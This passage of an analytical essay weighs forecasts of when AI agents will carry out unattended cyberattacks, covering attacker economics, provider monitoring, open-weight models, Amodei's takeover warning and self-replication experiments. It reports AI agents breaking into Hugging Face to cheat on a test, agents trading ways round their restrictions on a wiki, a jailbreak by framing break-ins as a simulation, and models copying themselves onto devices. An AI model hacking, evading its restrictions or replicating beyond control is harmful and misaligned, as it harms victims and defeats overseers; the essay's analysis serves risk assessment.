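A sceptic may also reply that a criminal who has such an agent should still have a person watch it, because hiring someone costs little next to a ransom and people catch mistakes. According to Cisco Talos, the sophistication of attackers who use AI varies widely with their own knowledge, which suggests that a knowledgeable person still improves an attack considerably.

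A human supervisor is worth paying for if the increase in the chance of success, multiplied by the prize, exceeds their wages. Suppose a supervisor earns $20 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each attempt, which costs $5, and this raises the chance of success from 8 to 9 percent. The supervisor then breaks even at a prize of $500. If a criminal expects only $50 from each victim, the supervisor adds an average of $0.50 per attempt and loses the criminal money. If the criminal expects $50,000, the supervisor adds an average of $500.

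But the cost of supervision adds up when there are many cheap attempts. If all 1,200 attempts in the October campaign had lasted 23 hours and each agent had needed five minutes of attention an hour, supervising them would have taken 2,300 hours. At $20 an hour, that is $46,000, about nine times what the hacker spent on tokens. Spending half an hour on each of the 100 sites the agents had already entered would have taken only 50 hours and cost $1,000.

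Attackers therefore have good reason to let agents break in unattended and leave a person to decide what to do with the results. Reports from that autumn fit this division of labour. Fortune's summary of Forlini's article says hackers are becoming "AI agent babysitters". A month later, Michael DeBolt of the intelligence company Intel 471 wrote that humans still choose the targets and make the key decisions. DeBolt's *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack* (2026) reports that his analysts found agents in use at every stage from reconnaissance to data theft, but only limited evidence of "consistently successful, fully autonomous intrusions".

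DeBolt's article is sponsored content from a company that sells intelligence about criminals, though it plays down the danger more than most such articles do. It is also compatible with Fagerland's account, because a campaign that fails at 11 of 12 sites can be profitable at $4 an attempt without being consistently successful.

Whether an operation with a "babysitter" is autonomous depends on what the babysitter does. It is still autonomous if they only pay the bills and check that the server is on, but not if they look through the list of sites the agents have broken into and tell the agents which to exploit further.

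In one part of the market, human labor is expensive. Zugec compares ransomware gangs to ride-hailing companies. The gang supplies the software and the name, while affiliates do the break-ins and typically keep about 80 percent of the ransom. A gang that replaced its affiliates with AI agents would keep the whole ransom, so, leaving aside computing costs, it would earn as much even if the agents succeeded only a fifth as often. Zugec nevertheless thinks autonomous ransomware is some way off and compares it to self-driving cars, which took longer than people expected.

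His figures give the gang's leaders a strong motive to remove the human, while affiliates have a motive to keep one, since for them an agent lets one person handle more victims. How soon the human disappears could depend on which group gets a working agent first.

### Turning access into money

The most serious objection is that turning access into money "is a lot harder than it looks", as Herley wrote. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once somebody notices them. A thief therefore needs money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a route the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. If mules are the bottleneck, a gang whose agents steal ten times as many bank passwords earns hardly any more.

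Prices in criminal markets support his view, at least for ordinary victims. Herley cites research that found criminals paid $100 to $180 for access to a thousand infected machines in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. Those prices are old and mostly for home computers, so access to a company's server should sell for more. But an attacker who spends $50 on each break-in needs that access to be worth several hundred times the price of one of those infected machines.

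Extortion doesn't need money mules, because the victim can pay in cryptocurrency and can't reverse the payment, but the victim still has to agree to pay. Bayou Title, one of the companies Aur0ra broke into, appeared on the group's leak site, which typically means the hackers tried to get a ransom and failed (Claims Journal, August 2026).

Zugec adds that victims pay because they expect to get their files back. If an AI-written program corrupted the encryption keys even 5 percent of the time, he argues, word would spread and other victims would stop paying. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that an attacker whose attempts fail 10 percent of the time loses only 10 percent of the value. They are right about break-ins on unmonitored machines, where the attacker loses only the failed attempt, but Zugec is right about unlocking files after payment, where one failure can make the next victim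 less willing to pay. An agent doesn't have to write its own encryption program, though, because it could use one that criminals have already tested.

There are some signs that AI can also help attackers cash out. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned in November of AI-assisted attacks that misuse trusted business processes to trigger payments directly. An attacker who can make a company's own systems issue a payment doesn't have to sell a password. These attacks were AI-assisted rather than unattended, though, and a bank may still be able to reverse a payment. Another of the hackers Fagerland watched told agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, where a successful theft would be much harder to reverse, but Fagerland reported only an attempt.

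Attackers can also steal AI computing, which they need themselves. Companies that use AI models hold digital keys that let their software send requests to a model and bill the company's account. Unit 42 describes thieves who take these keys and use the computing or resell it. Grey-market vendors already sell access to AI models at a fraction of the retail price, so a thief can sell stolen access without a money mule or a ransom negotiation. In October, after an AI agent had attacked the coding platform OpenCode for two days, intruders got into 1.4 percent of users' accounts and spent the users' money. Some users lost as much as $1,700, according to Forlini.

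On present evidence, cashing out limits profits more than breaking in does. Agents have made break-ins much cheaper, but no published case shows an agent turning a long series of them into money by itself. Agents could still reach the campaign milestone, because a person could sell the stolen data after they had finished. But the number of unattended attacks may grow much more slowly than their falling cost suggests, because someone still has to find buyers for large volumes of stolen data, such as card numbers.

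### Lee's leash

The calculation so far assumes that criminals can get a capable model and pay for it. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, thinks both conditions restrain them. A traditional botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one attacker's control, costs little to run because the victims supply the machines and the electricity. A swarm of AI agents needs a model and a great deal of computing. Lee told Sabin that this is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," because the provider of a commercial model can monitor attackers and cut them off, and attackers who use an open-weight model have to pay for the computing.

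Lee was responding to Amodei's warning that a swarm could take over the whole internet, and the argument is strong against a swarm of that size. A million agents each making one $4 attempt a day would cost $4 million a day. But at $4 each, the 1,200 attempts that Fagerland recorded cost about $4,800 in total.

Providers' controls limit autonomous attacks, but imperfectly. Booz Allen found in October that every leading American provider it tested restricted such attacks through refusals, screening or special authorisation. Models that refused to attack would still help find vulnerabilities, however. Aur0ra's hackers got past one restriction by telling the agent that the break-ins were a simulation. The hacker in the October campaign appears to have used Claude Code alongside DeepSeek for weeks, so monitoring evidently didn't stop the campaign quickly.

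Attackers who do lose access can switch to an open-weight model, as Anthropic has seen some of them do. The question then is how much worse the open model is. Several groups have tried to measure the gap:

| Estimate | Gap between open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity |
| AISI, models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity |
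| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months in general ability |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity |

The research group Epoch AI based its four-month figure on an index that combines many benchmarks, so the difference between its two figures suggests that open models lag further in hacking than in most other areas. The longer end of AISI's range matters more here because it comes from whole attacks. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match closed models' large jump in April.

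Open models can be good enough for a criminal who only wants weak targets. In October, GLM-5.3-Flash came seventh on Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index with an attack score of 70, compared with 86 for the best American model. It runs on a user's own computers, so no provider can monitor how it is used.

The measured gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is six to seven months. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had closed the gap, making the dispute over who should have access to Mythos irrelevant, but the measurements don't fully support that. The delay gives defenders time to find and patch flaws with the better models first. If the gap stays the same, though, open-weight models will reach the autumn 2026 level of the best closed ones in spring or early summer 2027, and after that nobody can withdraw them.

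The monitoring also sometimes hinders defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first asked a closed model for help, but its safeguards made it refuse. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from the developer of GLM-5.3-Flash.

As for the computing bill, open models are making it much smaller. AISI compared models on tasks that both always completed, which avoids the trap of counting cheap failures. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro was far larger, at $12.50 against 28 cents. (These are advertised prices, and an attacker's real costs may differ.)

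Attackers who use stolen keys can shift the bill to the keys' owners. Unit 42 notes that many providers don't limit how many tokens an account can use and bill only at the end of a cycle, so the victim may not notice until the attacker has used an enormous amount. An attacker with a stolen key to a commercial model is still exposed to the provider's monitoring, but a stolen key to a service that rents out open-weight models could let the attacker avoid both the bill and the monitoring, unless that service also watches its customers.

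Lee's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that a permanent, internet-wide swarm will appear within a year, but much less reason to doubt that a criminal can attack a thousand companies. Even the larger threat may not need very many agents. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would have to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

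### States

An intelligence service doesn't have to make money from an attack. If it wants a ministry's email, it succeeds when it can read the email. It has little reason to care whether an attempt costs $85 or $8,500. Carlini and colleagues left states out of their argument for this reason. In 2025 they thought states already had all the resources they needed and would gain little from the models of the time.

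Models have since improved enough to weaken the second half of that judgement. States have money but a limited number of skilled hackers, so agents could still let them watch many more targets. The espionage campaign of November 2025 was an early attempt at this.

The last term of the formula matters most to a state. A criminal whose agent sets off an alarm loses a server and tries another company, but a state may lose access it has kept for years, reveal its methods, or cause a diplomatic crisis. If a mistake would cost $10 million, a supervisor who lowers the chance of one from 2 percent to 1 percent saves an average of $100,000 per operation. States will therefore probably keep people in charge of their most sensitive operations long after criminals have stopped supervising cheap ones, even if both have the same agents.

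Some states steal for profit, as North Korea allegedly did from Bangladesh's central bank. State-backed thieves have the same trouble moving the money as other criminals, but their government protects them from arrest, and they can spend a year on a single bank.

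## What dates practitioners have given, and what each date assumes

Few practitioners attach a date to their forecasts. Axios' *How to protect against a major AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that former officials and security experts agreed in February 2026 that such an attack was coming, but they didn't say when. Dated forecasts are more useful because they can be proved wrong, although readers often have to work out which milestone the forecaster meant.

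### Forecasts that are coming due

In May 2025 Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, published an assessment of how AI would affect the cyber threat up to 2027. It judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, which in British intelligence assessments means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Because the forecast is about advanced attacks, it is closest to the chosen-target milestone. It assumes that AI's ability to run operations will lag behind its ability to find bugs.

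With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the main evidence against the NCSC's forecast is the break-in at Hugging Face. No person steered it, and it needed at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the NCSC was assessing what attackers would do, and no attacker ordered that break-in. No published case shows a criminal or a state running an attack that was both advanced and unattended. So the forecast has so far been about right on how attackers would use AI, although it was wrong about what AI could do by 2026.

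Epoch AI argued that the capability should not have surprised anyone, because expert assessments and benchmarks had already pointed to it. It's harder to forecast that a model will attack a company just to cheat on a test.

Google's forecast was shorter and vaguer. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, said in April 2026 that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet common. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes her as saying "we're going to see it very, very soon", apparently about these attacks. Her argument was mostly that tools were getting better at scanning for flaws, so organisations that patched badly would "have a real problem". This forecast doesn't assume that agents can beat hardened targets or stay hidden.

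In September Google still had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets, and in November it reported exploit_agent. The campaign against more than 1,200 online shops, which began in late September, fits Joyce's forecast better than exploit_agent does because its scale is on record. It started five months after she spoke, so her forecast of "very, very soon" was right on any reasonable reading.

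Frank Teruel of Arkose Labs, a company that fights online fraud, also predicted well. In July he said hackers would spend the next few months using agents to make their existing operations cheaper and faster, and would not try many new techniques, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). In November the NCSC described a marked rise in attacks that used AI but exploited no new weaknesses, much as he had predicted. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) extends this view to 2028 and forecasts "capability packaging", in which criminals who could never find a new flaw buy or download tools that do most of the hacking for them. Frameworks such as CAIRN already fit that description.

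Booz Allen's forecast is easier to check. When it published its Cyber Weapon Index in September 2026, it expected most models to be able to reliably complete the kill chain on its test network within six months, or by about March 2027. Only one of the 18 models could do so at the time. By October 28, three of 30 could, according to Booz Allen's update.

That is slow progress. A model doesn't improve after its release, so the share can rise only if better models join the index. Twelve joined between September and late October. If Claude Mythos is still one of the three that qualify, at most two of those twelve do, or one in six. If another 30 models join by March and none leave, a majority would be 31 of 60, so 28 of the 30 new models would have to qualify.

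However, the count understates what the models can do. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack, so their place in the index is weak evidence of their ability. Booz Allen also found that a harness could close the gap for weaker models. The index tests models without a harness, so if "most models" means models with a good one, the forecast could come true without the index showing it. With or without a harness, the milestone looks like an easier version of the chosen target, because Booz Allen calls its test network defended but doesn't describe anyone responding to the attacks.

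Booz Allen also makes longer forecasts in the same report. It expects that within months AI will find unknown flaws and exploit them in the middle of an operation. GPT-6 Astra has done some original research of this kind on AISI's test network, but the known criminal campaigns have relied on old flaws or recent patches. Booz Allen expects the advantage to begin shifting back to defenders, who know their own networks, within one to two years. It says that coordinated countermeasures, including deception, cut attackers' success by more than 95 percent in its tests, but it doesn't describe those tests. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) also expected AI to favour attackers in the short term. They thought a coordinated effort could eventually tip the balance towards defenders, but they gave no years.

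No forecasting panel appears to have asked a large group of experts in 2026 when they expect these milestones. The closest study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts judged which AI risks matter most. One comment in it describes agentic attacks as big and probably impossible to stop completely, but "likely recoverable if we prepare". That is a view about how bad the attacks would be, which someone could hold whether they expect them next month or in 2035.

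| Forecast | Closest milestone | What it assumes | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 | Chosen target | Operations lag behind bug finding | One exception, which no attacker ordered |
| Joyce, Google, April 2026: mass agentic attacks "very, very soon" | Campaign | Neglected machines are enough | About right |
| Teruel, Arkose Labs, July 2026: cheaper versions of old operations for a few months | Weak target | Costs matter more than new techniques | About right |
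| Booz Allen, September 2026: most models complete the kill chain by about March 2027 | Chosen target, on a test network | Operations improve fast | Three of 30 models |
| Amodei, Anthropic, September 2026: a swarm could take over the internet by March to September 2027 | Far beyond the campaign | Nearly every crux favours attackers | Not yet due |

The two forecasts that have been most accurate so far also assumed the least. Joyce and Teruel both expected attackers to do familiar things more cheaply, and neither forecast depended on a difficult, disputed question being resolved in the attackers' favor.

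### Amodei's warning about the whole internet

Amodei published his warning on September 12, 2026, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that had broken into Hugging Face might be able to seize the whole internet through "a persistent botnet" (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

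The wording is more cautious than most of the headlines. Amodei describes a worry about what a swarm could be capable of, and he does not predict that one will do it. But even the capability requires at least four things:

- Exploitation at scale: the agents can break into a large share of the world's machines, which run very different software.
- Persistence: they can keep control after owners restart, patch or replace those machines.
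- Computing power: they can go on running somewhere that nobody can simply switch off.
- Weak response: companies, internet providers and police fail to contain them in time.

Greg Notch of Expel objected that the essay didn't argue for any of these premises. He told Sabin that you can invent endless science-fiction plots "if you don't have to show your predicates". The complaint is fair, because the essay gave few specifics. It puts the burden of proof on Amodei, but it isn't evidence that the premises are false.

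Numa Dhamani of iVerify questioned the first premise, telling Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive even for AI agents, because it runs across so many separate networks and technologies. An exploit for one brand of router won't work on another. An agent can write a new exploit for each product, as exploit_agent tries to do, but it would still have to succeed against hardened machines as well as neglected ones. Dhamani is almost certainly right about the internet as a whole, but the first premise is more plausible for parts of it where everyone uses the same software. Researchers at the company Calif used AI to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the messaging app WeChat and spread to each victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. However, people still directed that work, and the worm targeted only one app.

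Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, said the essay was "not a credible warning". According to Johnson, he objected that it didn't explain how the exploitation would work, how the botnet would persist, or how it would escape law enforcement. He also said that it assumed there would be no monitoring. These objections cover all of the essay's premises except the one about computing power.

An earlier incident provides some evidence for Amodei's side on persistence. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had used a largely dormant German programmers' wiki to exchange answers and ways round their restrictions. Franzen reports that they left about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 identities, and that researchers later found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used in similar ways. Agents can evidently keep a shared channel open on other people's machines, but these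 agents only stored messages there and were still running on OpenAI's computers.

The third premise is open to Matt Tait's objection that Anthropic's most capable models need machines found essentially only in data centres. The objection is strong here because Amodei had a very capable swarm in mind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't face this problem because OpenAI supplied the computing, which also meant that OpenAI could switch them off. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technologies, suggested a way round the problem in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). An agent could get itself running at a cloud provider by paying or by hiding in someone else's account. "They can't unplug you," he said. But a cloud provider can shut off a customer once it notices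 what the customer is doing. Rob T. Lee's "leash" also still applies, because someone has to pay for the computing.

The fourth premise is harder to judge from experience. Hugging Face took about two days to shut the agents out, and most organisations would probably do worse. But an attack on the whole internet would face far more defenders than one company's staff, including providers who can cut off infected machines and vendors who can issue emergency patches. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, made a related point about an earlier study of self-copying AI by Palisade, an AI safety group. He said in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the test environments were "like soft jelly" and that the results might look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

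All four premises have to hold at once. If each had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. They aren't independent, since a model good enough to break into almost anything would probably also be better at persisting, so the true figure should be higher for the same individual chances. Part of the dispute may come from how people treat such odds. A security professional can reasonably call a 6 percent forecast far-fetched when it is stated as a warning, but a 6 percent chance of $200 billion in damage is still an average loss of $12 billion. Amodei gave no probability, so it isn't clear whether he and his critics disagree about the odds or about how high the odds must be to justify a warning.

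### Anthropic's October experiments

A month later, Anthropic published experiments relevant to persistence and computing power. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether a small model could run on cheap devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), which is tiny compared with the leading models, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

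Models with up to 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the individual steps needed to copy themselves, but they made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, the much larger open-weight model that Hugging Face used for its investigation, could complete the whole process in simplified tests, as could stronger models. Those tests lacked some security measures, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman calculated that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026, and that small self-replicating models may be possible soon after.

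This partly answers Tait, because a botnet that runs on a million television boxes doesn't need a data centre and has no central point where anyone could turn it off. But Amodei described a different botnet, one that can both break into hardened systems and copy itself. The models that can break into hardened systems don't fit on a television box, and the models that do fit couldn't yet copy themselves reliably even in a simplified test. Anthropic suggests that small replicators might close this gap by taking over more powerful processors in data centres, but data centres are much better defended than household appliances.

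Zhou and Freeman also concede that such a replicator would be slow, with a doubling time of days, which matters a great deal for the fourth premise. If the number of copies doubled every three days, a botnet that started with one device would take about 60 days to reach a million. If defenders cleaned up 30 percent of the copies in each three-day period, it would take about four months, and if they cleaned up half, the botnet would stop growing. Ordinary malware leaves defenders much less time. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that Mirai, a program that hijacked cameras and routers in 2016, initially doubled about every 75 minutes. To stop growth at that speed, defenders would have to clean up half of all copies every 75 minutes.

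An AI replicator could work out unfamiliar devices on its own, whereas Mirai could spread only as far as its fixed list of passwords worked. This ability to improvise troubled Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

Geo News reports that Ciaran Martin called the work an interesting technical paper but saw no security crisis in getting a small model to run on cheap televisions. That is a fair assessment of the hardware result, but it gives too little weight to the finding that larger open-weight models could already copy themselves from start to finish. He is right, though, that the tests leave most of his September objections unanswered, because they did not measure how many real devices a small model could break into or how it would fare once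 internet providers began to block it.

Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology took a position between the two. She thought it reasonable, after the incidents of the previous three months, to consider AI that spreads by itself, but warned against treating the scenario as a prediction. The chance is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed," she told the reporters.

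### Large damage without a takeover

Some practitioners think the argument about taking over the internet distracts from smaller events that would still be very bad. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thinks persistent swarms could do many billions of dollars of damage today through a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making fairly good decisions very quickly could cause serious disruption.

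Disruption on this scale has already happened by accident. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, according to ABC News. An attacker who controlled such an update could have done the same on purpose. Agents have also reportedly gone after this kind of target. Franzen cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a widely used store of software packages, in May 2026, and that researchers linked them to hundreds of malicious packages.

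This scenario requires much less than Amodei's. The agents have to break into a handful of suppliers instead of most of the internet, and they can do the damage before anyone responds, so persistence hardly matters. They can also run on rented or stolen computing for the few days the attack takes. However, the agents have to target specific suppliers, many of which are well defended, so the scenario still depends on them beating good defences at least a few times. Someone can reasonably reject Amodei's botnet and still expect a very expensive AI attack in 2027.

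### How far role and interest explain the split

Practitioners see different samples of attacks. An AI developer sees what people do with its own models. CNAS's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign only because the attackers used its platform. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic would not have seen the campaign. But developers also see new models months before anyone else, which gives them good reason to expect autonomous attacks sooner.

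Incident responders mostly see victims who noticed something wrong and called for help. Former officials know how states run careful operations and how governments take botnets down, but many have probably not worked with unreleased models. No one sees all the evidence. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists six sources of it, from controlled tests to the monitoring of criminal forums, and warns that commercial companies may not share the evidence they hold.

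Developers tend to talk about what a model can do, while responders and officials talk about what attackers have done, because they see different evidence. Attackers normally start using a capability only after models have it, so developers will give earlier dates even if both groups read their own evidence correctly.

Different practitioners also benefit from different answers. Frightened customers buy more security products. *AI Can Hack Everything?*, whose writer had published four articles about the dangers of Mythos-class AI in four months, complained that vendors were now selling "AI-proof" endpoint protection. Google and Booz Allen both sell defences against the attacks they describe. A developer benefits if people think its models are powerful, although Amodei was also calling for limits on his own industry, which could cost Anthropic a lot of money. The only step he committed Anthropic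 to taking alone was to give outside evaluators permanent access, and Franzen notes that this does not slow its training. Former officials have less obvious interests, but people who spent years running national defences have some reason to believe that established defences work.

Role and commercial interest seem to explain some of the difference in emphasis but not much of the difference in conclusions, because people at security companies disagree with one another. Notch, Dhamani and Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade all work for security companies and doubt the takeover, while Madduluri, who works for another, is more alarmed. Guerrero-Saade also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, yet he told ABC News that the Hugging Face hack was an example of negligence. Security companies' publications differ too. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* says that the era of agentic attackers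 "has effectively arrived" and that only malicious intent is missing. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* stresses that stealth is hard to teach, because there is no public collection of stealthy methods to learn from and nothing in training on code rewards an agent for not getting caught. These are only a few people, and journalists chose many of them, perhaps because they disagreed.

Commercial interests don't refute anyone's argument either. The strength of Tait's point about specialised machines doesn't depend on who makes it, because anyone can check what hardware a large model needs. Sophos's point about stealth fails if a developer starts rewarding agents for avoiding detection in a cyber range, regardless of what Sophos sells.

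A source's vested interest matters more when readers have to take its word for a claim. Outsiders can't easily check how much help Anthropic's small models had or what Booz Allen's countermeasures were, so it is reasonable to wait for someone else to repeat those results. Companies also choose which results to publish. Similar caution applies to sceptics, for example when a former official says that the authorities would contain a botnet in time.

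### From answers to dates

Most of the remaining disagreement about dates comes from different answers to the five cruxes. In the table, "early" means by the end of 2027, "middle" means 2028 to 2030, and "late" means after 2030. The entries are rough judgements about what each answer implies. The weak-target milestone has no column because an unattended intrusion took place in July 2026, so the answers to the cruxes don't affect its date.

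A reader can use the table by choosing one answer for each crux and taking the latest date in each column, since a single unsolved problem can delay a milestone. This is a simplification, because an agent that is very good at one thing can sometimes make up for being bad at another. Someone who picks the first answer every time gets early dates for both milestones. A colleague who differs only in expecting defenders to isolate machines safely within minutes gets a late date for the chosen target but a middle one for the campaign, because a campaign can skip well-defended victims.

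| Crux | Answer | Chosen target | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit reliability | AI-written exploits already work dependably on hardened targets | Early | – |
| | They will after another few generations of models | Middle | – |
| | Hard flaws stay hard, and one failure gives the exploit away | Late | – |
| Detection | Noisy agents finish before anyone responds | Early | Early |
| | Agents have to learn to work quietly, and training can teach them | Middle | Middle |
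| | Defenders learn to isolate machines safely within minutes | Late | Middle |
| Knowledge of the target | A person can research the target before the start order | Early | – |
| | The agent can work it out from files and permissions once inside | Middle | – |
| | The agent needs many months to learn habits that nobody wrote down | Late | – |
| Finding bugs and running operations | Progress at one brings progress at the other | Early | Early |
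| | Agents improve at most stages but lag at evasion and at long operations | Middle | Middle |
| | Operations improve only through slow practice on real networks | Late | Late |
| Attacker economics | Cheap break-ins pay, and a person can sell the results afterwards | – | Early |
| | They pay only once open-weight models get better and cheaper | – | Middle |
| | The difficulty of cashing out uses up the profit | – | Late |
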